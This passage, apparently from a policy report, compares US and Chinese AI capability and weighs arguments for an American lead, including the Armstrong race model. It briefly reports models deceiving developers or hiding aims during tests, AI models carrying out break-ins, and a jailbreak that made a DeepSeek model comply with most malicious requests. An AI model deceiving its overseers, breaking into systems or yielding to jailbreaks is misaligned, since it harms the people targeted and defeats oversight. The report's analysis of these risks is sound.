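Zhipu had claimed more, placing GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI's scores help explain the disagreement. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent. On a private test written by CAISI, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Good models all score near the maximum on old public tests, and they may have seen the questions in training.

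Verdicts varied most on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after K3's release, when the model had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and apps on the Arena leaderboard. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable with the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had put K3 third in the world, but that newer models had pushed it to ninth by mid-September.

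Government testers found K3 much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of their own choosing, on about 20 of the flaws, while K3 managed it on none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. The testers called these results preliminary, and they had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

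Earlier that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the same simulated network. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned that the result covered only hacking and did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

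By late November 2026, the gap looked wider again. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap might grow to nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and some of the new ones suited Chinese models less well, which explains part of the apparent fall in their scores.

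| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Chinese or open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
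| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3, general ability | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Most of these figures fall between four and eight months, but company leaders have not always stayed within that range. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants to sell more chips to China, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Hassabis came closer to the measurements in January 2026. He said that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that their makers had not yet shown they could push past the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reported the British results in his newsletter and commented that "the gap has shrunk" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*).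 That was true of hacking in July, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about AI in general.

All of these comparisons also go by release dates. If OpenAI finishes a model in March and holds it back until June, the measured lead shrinks by three months, even though OpenAI is no less capable. Outsiders can't see how far either country's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones.

### Why months, chips and customers give different answers

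The United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, but its models are only about six months ahead. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers can follow the leader's work. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) also credits more efficient designs, smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation.

Computing power matters more after a model is finished, because it limits how many copies can run. Suppose a Chinese company matches an American model after six months, but China has a sixteenth of the computing power. It can then run about a sixteenth as many copies. That difference is mostly commercial if the copies are answering customers' emails, but it could matter more than the six-month delay if they are looking for flaws in foreign computer networks or doing AI research. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded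 after K3's release, also raised the possibility that the ratio of computing power matters more than the gap in capability.

This advantage will probably grow. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without that ability have improved by six points a year. A seven-month lag equals about eight points at the faster pace and three or four at the slower one.

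Customers usually buy a model that does the job at a price they like, rather than the best one. UK AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both could solve every time, and found that Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track.

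Download counts can also mislead. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. China leads in giving models away to developers, while the United States leads in selling them and attracting ordinary users. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could lose ground to cheaper open-weight models. That could happen even if the American lead, measured in months, held steady.

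### Is the race to superintelligence an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. He saw little evidence that China's leaders were trying to win the race that American executives and officials describe, but he feared that the story could come true if it convinced Beijing that it had to race. He did not dismiss the dominance doctrine. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called it plausible that AI would at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

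The American half of his claim is easy to support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It also quotes Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 wanted "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

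Chinese AI policy, including the national AI plan of 2017 and the more recent AI Plus initiative, mostly aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. AI Plus sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Chan told Congress that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who were running other races, in efficiency, adoption and robotics. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) described a similar strategy of building cheap, open models that are easy to export.

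Xi Jinping's words fit this reading. The day after K3's release, he told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world should not want its companies to publish their best models, although it might if it thought it was behind, because free models take customers from the leaders.

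There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it a month later. The phrase is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", so it's unclear which the leaders meant. China's armed forces want AI for attack and defence. Chan, who thinks the Chinese government is not chasing AGI, nevertheless compared its effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. A country with plenty of chips could quickly decide to pursue AGI.

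The heads of Chinese companies sound much more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. That September, he told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

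Liang and Wu have said far less about catastrophe, and neither has published anything like Amodei's essays on the subject. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024, which included testing models for dangerous behaviour, but a joint pledge is weak evidence of what any one executive fears. The most striking warning from DeepSeek came from the researcher Chen Deli, who told a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should warn the public. He was worried about economic disruption, not loss of control. The silence of the others is hard to interpret because Chinese executives rarely publish personal manifestos on political questions.

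Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis therefore fits the Chinese government well but Chinese companies poorly. Rendall and colleagues made a cautious version of the same claim in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Even if they are right, this is only partly reassuring, because a country that keeps following the leader could reach superintelligence without ever deciding to race.

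### Six reasons to think China is winning

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, examined in ChinaTalk in December 2026 why so many Americans believe China is about to win the race when it has been months behind for years. Qian collected six claims that people use to argue against slowing down, three about what goes into AI and three about what comes out, and called them the "but China" bundle.

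Talent, electricity and data all affect model capability. Qian found that talent still flows to America. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. 80,000 Hours is more concerned, noting that more and more of China's top researchers stay in China. Both findings can be true, because Qian counts researchers who had already left China.

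The claim Musk has pressed hardest is that China has an advantage in electricity. In January 2026, he predicted that China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI computing power, largely because it could supply the electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't help a lab that lacks advanced chips. Qian argues convincingly that a slowdown of some months would not let China catch up, but over ten years China may have the advanced chips as well as the electricity.

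Qian disputed the claim that a surveillance state must have more data to train on. She answered that labs in both countries learn mostly from the same Western internet, where Chinese makes up about 1 per cent of the content. Surveillance data such as messages and camera footage is also not much use for post-training, the later stage in which developers use specialised tasks and feedback to improve a model's skills. Much of the recent progress comes from that stage, which may take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024, according to an estimate she cites.

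Her other three claims are that China is ahead in making money from AI, in the use of open models and in spreading AI through the economy. These are little direct evidence of how capable its models are. Revenue can pay for chips, but Chinese companies earn much less than American ones. The claims about open models and spread may well be true, and they matter a good deal if the race is the one Brad Smith describes. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia at Harvard argues, conversely, that having the best language models doesn't put robots on factory floors, which takes local governments, investors and manufacturers willing to use them.

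Qian thinks the bundle survives more because of anxiety than evidence. On a trip to Washington, several people told her the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

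## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Some people in Washington want to get further ahead before slowing down. One argument for this is that a developer with a rival close behind has to choose between testing a model properly and staying in front, while one with a two-year lead can do both. Amodei has done the most to develop this argument, although the lead had a different purpose in the first version he published.

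### From the entente to the *2028* paper

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) was mostly about the good that AI could do, but it also proposed an "entente strategy" for world politics. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to every country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even the worst adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

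In *The Hopium Wars*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024) quoted this passage at length to attack it. He noted that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, also used the word "entente", and that others privately called the strategy "crush China". Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, supported the plan but wanted Beijing to get the carrot only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. He thought this could work if democracies had a monopoly on the most powerful AI, which is much more than the temporary advantage Amodei had asked for.

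In the entente passage, the coalition uses its lead to bargain. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei explained how a lead could also make AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making sure its own systems were safe, which would still leave it 18 months ahead.

He said a country could stay ahead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. He argued for export controls because holding a rival back leaves more time to be careful, while moving faster leaves less. He was not sure that it would work, and said that "it may be futile".

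Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes the argument through two scenarios. In the one Anthropic hopes for, the US government closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops Chinese labs from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules.

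In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than America does, its military hackers get into infrastructure around the world, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI that is good enough for much of the poorer world.

The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* that Anthropic's paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic was lobbying as well as forecasting, and its two scenarios are more useful for lobbying than four would be. The other two are that the United States has an 18-month lead and uses none of it for safety, or has a six-month lead and agrees on limits with China.

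OpenAI has accepted parts of the argument but has sought the extra time by means other than a lead. In its 2018 charter, it promised to help a careful rival that was ahead, because it feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave too little time for adequate precautions. In February 2023, Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest course was to reach AGI fairly soon and progress gradually from then on, which would leave time to solve safety problems as they appeared. In September 2026, he said that safety techniques need to stay ahead of what models can do, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Amodei would agree, but it doesn't follow that a lead over China is the way to keep those techniques ahead.

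Hassabis has emphasized coordination more. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require companies and countries to coordinate. Amodei replied that if America stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between the two of them, and that he was confident they could work it out.

### What has to be true

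The argument has five premises:

1. Extra time makes AI safer.
2. A close race makes everyone careless.
3. A Chinese developer in front would take less care than an American one.
4. The United States can widen its lead without speeding up the race.
5. The leader will spend the lead on safety.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still expect no benefit, because a lead doesn't make anything safer unless someone uses the extra time for safety work. The third premise is also necessary. If Chinese developers were just as careful, a Chinese lead would provide as much time for safety as an American one, and Americans would need some other reason to want to be first.

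### Six months or twenty years

The best evidence that time helps comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used this head start to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a hostile government had got such a model first, it could have used the same flaws to break in.

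A security bug is an easy case, though, because engineers can see whether they have fixed it without understanding the model's aims. It's much harder to check whether a model has aims of its own that it hides during tests.

Tegmark's main objection is that developers are closer to building AGI than to solving this harder problem of how to control it, and he sees "no end in sight" to the work on control. He therefore calls the contest a suicide race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if the winner builds something that nobody can control, both sides lose everything.

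He would allow what he calls tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, as long as they meet national safety standards. AGI developers would have to wait until they could show quantitatively that it was safe, as jet engine makers do. He thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades.

So Amodei and Tegmark disagree partly about how long it takes to make a powerful model safe. A two-year lead is plenty if six months of careful work is enough, but if the work takes 20 years, no proposed lead comes close, and only an agreement or a ban could provide the time. Neither man can prove his figure. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments for extreme danger were suggestive enough to worry him, but nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" should be to find better evidence.

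That is a fair request, but it concerns whether governments can be persuaded to stop, not whether six months is enough. His example was also only an illustration. He didn't say what the engineers would do in those six months or how they would know they had finished.

### Why a close rival makes developers careless

Amodei defends the second premise by arguing that if two countries are level in AI, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can risk stopping for safety checks. Governments face the same problem when they regulate AI. Opponents of American AI laws had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and Amodei called their argument "absolutely correct". He proposed that America build a large enough lead to slow down without China overtaking it.

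A small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) partly supports him. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster. Taking precautions slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

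A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, which ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At an enmity of 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is 0.3 ahead, and that enmity is 1, meaning the second team considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by going just below 0.2, which would give it about a 20 per cent chance of success. It takes the gamble because staying behind is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team would have to drop to zero to win, and it has no reason to try because a team with no safety is certain to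 cause a disaster.

If the enmity is 0.5 and the lead is the same, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could still overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, for about a 30 per cent chance of success, which is worth 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success. The second team values that success at 0.5, so staying behind is also worth 0.3, and it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to overtake.

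The same comparison gives a general limit on the leader's safety level. For the follower, overtaking is worth the leader's safety level minus the lead, and staying behind is worth the leader's safety level multiplied by (1 − enmity). Overtaking is therefore better when the leader's safety level multiplied by the enmity is greater than the lead. To keep the follower from gaining by overtaking, the leader can choose a safety level of at most the lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

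| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Halving the enmity makes the leader just as safe as doubling the lead does. Amodei has mostly argued for a larger lead. In the ChinaTalk interview, he was sceptical about cooperation with China. He imagined that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, and thought that gain was worth having.

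Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, when two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67 per cent if both teams know both. A team that knows a rival is just behind it cuts corners on safety. If this holds outside the model, the estimates of the lead that research institutes and governments keep publishing could add to the danger.

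In the model, the first AI decides everything, whereas Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If Anthropic is right, the model probably exaggerates the danger, because a team that expects another chance next year has less reason to risk a disaster to win this year.

In the model, safety also depends on how far the leader is ahead of the second-best team, whoever that is. Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and a two-year lead over DeepSeek would do little for safety if OpenAI were three weeks behind. Amodei recognized this problem in 2025 and replied that one law could bind all the American companies, while nothing comparable could bind both the United States and China. His argument for a lead over China therefore depends on the United States having such a law.

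American companies also pointed to Chinese competition long before the race was close. In 2018, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies may therefore keep citing Chinese competition even if the American lead grows.

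### If a Chinese developer were in front

Anthropic's evidence on Chinese developers is mostly about whether they publish safety test results and whether their models refuse harmful requests. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on CBRN weapons. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Chinese labs also often release open weights, which adds to the problem.

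This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse. It's weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still deceive its developers. The labs may also run tests that they don't publish. All of them were also behind American companies, and a lab has less reason to worry about releasing a model when more capable ones are already on sale. Their conduct as followers may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave if they led.

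In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy, argued that China takes the risks seriously, contrary to the common view that Beijing doesn't care. She wrote that it is planning a good deal of regulation but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She also thought that a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. But she expected China to close itself off and not share what had happened, judging by how it handled COVID-19.

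Her account gives some support to both sides. The Chinese government might stop a dangerous project faster than the American government would, since it has more power over its companies. But if it hid an accident, developers elsewhere could repeat the mistake. The American record isn't perfect either, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have carried out break-ins, but both companies disclosed them.

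### Getting further ahead without feeding the race

Some evidence suggests that the United States can hold China back without American labs having to work faster. After Washington tightened its chip rules in late 2026, Tencent's president admitted that the company would train its models more slowly, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

But Amodei has always proposed more than holding China back. The entente strategy included "scaling quickly", which Tegmark translated as "racing to build AGI". Tegmark argued that if the West pursues the strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will then cut corners. The *2028* paper also calls for democracies to adopt AI faster, and describes 2026 as a probable "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. Amodei admitted in 2025 that America would have to accelerate somewhat, and that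 this would leave less time to be careful.

Transformer objects that talk of a race does damage by itself, because it distorts the debate in both countries and undermines cooperation when it is most needed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argued more broadly that people who think racing is in a country's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

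In the Armstrong model, a policy that widens the lead can still make things worse if it raises enmity by a larger proportion. For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 allow the leader a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.4, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China down and enmity rises to 0.8, the safety level the leader can maintain falls to 0.5.

Supporters answer that a lead makes China more willing to cooperate. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that the Chinese Communist Party seeks power and is therefore much more likely to agree to safety measures when American AI is comfortably ahead. Anthropic makes the same claim. It could be true, since a country that is losing a contest has more to gain from limits on it, but neither source gives an example of this happening with AI. The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue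 in September 2026, when the American lead was about six months and hardly comfortable. Meanwhile, the state newspaper China Daily described Amodei's proposal to slow down as a "self-serving bid for profit".

### What a six-month delay would cost

America would lose less of its lead by slowing down if Chinese labs rely heavily on American work. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs.

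The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, the institute estimated that the American labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a lab that waits can also buy training data and practice tasks for its models at a fraction of the original price.

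Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the best Chinese model is six and a half months behind, so that it matches the best American model of mid-June 2026. American labs then make no progress for six months. If Chinese labs keep advancing at their usual pace, on 1 July they match the American frontier of mid-December 2026, and the American lead has shrunk to two weeks.

If Chinese labs make half as much progress because they have less new American work to learn from, they advance by only three months. On 1 July, they match the American frontier of mid-September of the previous year. The lead is then three and a half months, so the same delay has shortened it by three months instead of six.

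| China's position before the delay | Chinese progress lost during it | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 months behind | None | 0 to 1 month |
| 6 to 7 months behind | Half | 3 to 4 months |
| 13 to 14 months behind, unable to follow | None | 7 to 8 months |

Nobody has measured whether half is the right share. In a slowdown, Chinese labs could at first keep learning from the American models they had not yet matched, so it would probably set them back little in the early months and more as they caught up. ChinaTalk expects America to lose a sizable part of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it. It is more hopeful about a different policy, in which American labs keep building but release each model six months later. If learning from American models saves Chinese labs about six months, the delay could set them back about as much as it does American labs, and America's lead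 might hardly change.

*America First*, a newsletter essay written after the release of Kimi K3, reached a similar conclusion from the companies' own claims. If Chinese models improve mainly by copying American ones, then slowing American models might slow both without a treaty. The writer called this speculation and asked for the missing measurement of how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. The more American executives blame distillation of their models for China's progress, the weaker their argument that China would race past them if they slowed down.

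The last row of the table is the strongest case for treating controls on chips and distillation as safety policy. If China could not follow, America could stop for six months and still have a slightly larger lead than it has today. But America could not get that lead soon, because even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the gap would take seven months to grow by seven months.

Amodei's original example of a two-year lead also looks generous by these estimates. It is about ten months longer than the lead ChinaTalk thinks America would have if China could not follow it at all. The lower end of the 12 to 24 months in the *2028* paper is possible, but the upper end would need something more, such as a much larger advantage in computing power. Amodei proposed spending a quarter of the lead on safety, which would be about seven weeks of the actual lead in December 2026.

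### Who would spend the lead

The *2028* paper sets a target for the size of the lead, but not for how much of it should be used for safety. Even in the hopeful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. The lead could grow while American labs slowed down for safety if China slowed down even more, but the scenario looks more like the US preserving its lead than using it for safety.

In September 2026, Amodei said that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. This is a change from his 2025 example, in which America kept 18 months of its lead in reserve. If American labs slowed down by the full length of their lead, they would end up level with China, which is the situation he most wants to avoid. So they have to keep some of the lead, but he has not said how much.

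Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks this vagueness could last forever. As long as nobody says how large a lead would be enough, "get ahead first" can be used against every proposal to slow down. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi in an interview for the Global Times that "no company will actually slow down", because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. He was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper about American companies, but the incentive he described is real. The first American lab to spend three months on extra tests loses customers to its American rivals, however far behind China is.

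In the Armstrong model, the leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it gives up as much speed as it can for safety without losing the lead. Real companies and governments have a reason to keep a wide lead, because a company can use one to attract customers and investors, and a government can use one against its adversaries.

Amodei still argues, as he did in 2025, that a law can make every American company spend the same amount of time on safety. The 60-to-90-day waiting period he proposed in November 2026 would be a start. If Chinese labs lost no time during it, one 90-day wait would use up a little under half of the current lead, and two in the same year would use up nearly all of it.

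## The argument that democracies must build it first

A lead over China could also matter for reasons other than time for safety work. Even if engineers solved the safety problem, a dictator could use obedient models to seize or keep power. On this argument, an authoritarian state's lead in AI would be a catastrophe in itself.

### From an international agency to "democratic AI"

OpenAI initially held nearly the opposite view. The post *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, treated superintelligence as dangerous no matter who built it. It proposed an international authority over every AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Like the atomic energy agency, the authority would carry out inspections and require audits, and it could restrict how developers used their models.

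In June 2023, Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing. He praised China's AI researchers and asked for their help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said this work needed the best minds in the world. He was treating China as a partner on safety, though he wasn't offering to share models.

In a Washington Post article of July 2024, Sam Altman described a choice between AI that America and its allies spread around the world and AI that authoritarian governments use to cement their power (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). "There is no third option," he wrote. He predicted that if those governments took the lead, they would force American companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024).

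Altman's own 2023 proposal for an international agency had been a third option, since the agency would presumably have included China. In 2024 he still mentioned it as one possible model, and he wrote that America would have to keep talking to China. But The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* summarized his main requests that year as tighter security, more infrastructure, trade diplomacy for AI and new global norms. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

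### The other companies' versions

Google adopted the argument while loosening its own rules. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, it replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote in the accompanying post that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights.

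A week later, Anthropic called the AI summit in Paris a missed opportunity. It first demanded that democratic societies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use the technology to gain global military dominance. Its second concern was misuse and loss of control, and its third was economic disruption. Anthropic was more specific than Google about what it feared, and it wanted governments to pay more attention to who gets chips and the machines that make them.

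Meta and Microsoft have made a more commercial version of the argument, concerned more with market share than with tyranny. In November 2024, Meta's Nick Clegg announced that American defence agencies could use the company's Llama models, and wrote that the democratic world would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. In January 2025, Brad Smith of Microsoft warned that a country that standardized on a Chinese AI platform would probably keep relying on it.

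Musk has made a different argument. In June 2023, he said he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China could threaten their government's hold on power. If that is right, a dictator has as much reason as anyone to fear losing control of AI, and the United States and China have something to cooperate on. xAI has published little about democracies, although it sells its models to the Pentagon.

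### Why an AI dictatorship might last

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people are expensive and sometimes refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, China would need almost eight million staff.

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this limit by taking over surveillance and policing. He also fears chatbots that shape a user's opinions over years, and an AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", that advises the ruler.

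Dictatorships also fall for reasons that surveillance doesn't remove, such as a failing economy or a fight over who succeeds the leader. But a ruler whose police and soldiers were machines would have fewer people who could turn against him.

The argument depends heavily on whether the dictatorship would be permanent, because trying to prevent it means accepting other risks. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese-led future from 30 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 10 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is worthwhile, because the total chance of disaster falls from 35 to 20 per cent. But a Chinese-led future might be only a tenth as bad as losing control, because a dictatorship would eventually end, whereas extinction is permanent. In that case the 30 and 10 per cent count as only 3 and 1, so the weighted total rises from 8 to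 11 and racing makes things worse.

Being first would also do little for people in China. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and a government could read its citizens' messages with a model six months behind the world's best. An American lead would therefore mostly protect people outside China, unless democracies used it to force change inside. Amodei does want democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is much more aggressive than staying ahead.

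### Whether the leader sets the rules

Altman and Amodei both assume that the country that leads in AI will shape the world to suit itself. The early history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this assumption. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union refused its 1946 terms for international control of atomic energy and tested its own bomb in 1949.

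A government can also set rules without leading in AI. The European Union has no company to match the American labs, but OpenAI wrote its legal framework partly to satisfy European law, because it wants to sell in Europe. This kind of influence, however, doesn't protect against military dominance, which worries Amodei most.

He answers the nuclear comparison by arguing that recursive self-improvement may let the leader stay ahead permanently. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with far better AI, which might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, though he admits this may prove impossible. If AI spreads the way nuclear weapons did, the leader gets a few years of extra influence, and the case for accepting large risks to be first is much weaker.

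### The uses Amodei would forbid to democracies

The argument also assumes that democratic governments and American companies can be trusted with the power they want to keep from China. Amodei doesn't take this for granted, because democracies' safeguards against officials using the army or the intelligence services on their own people partly depend on those officials needing many others to cooperate, and AI tools take very few people to run. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

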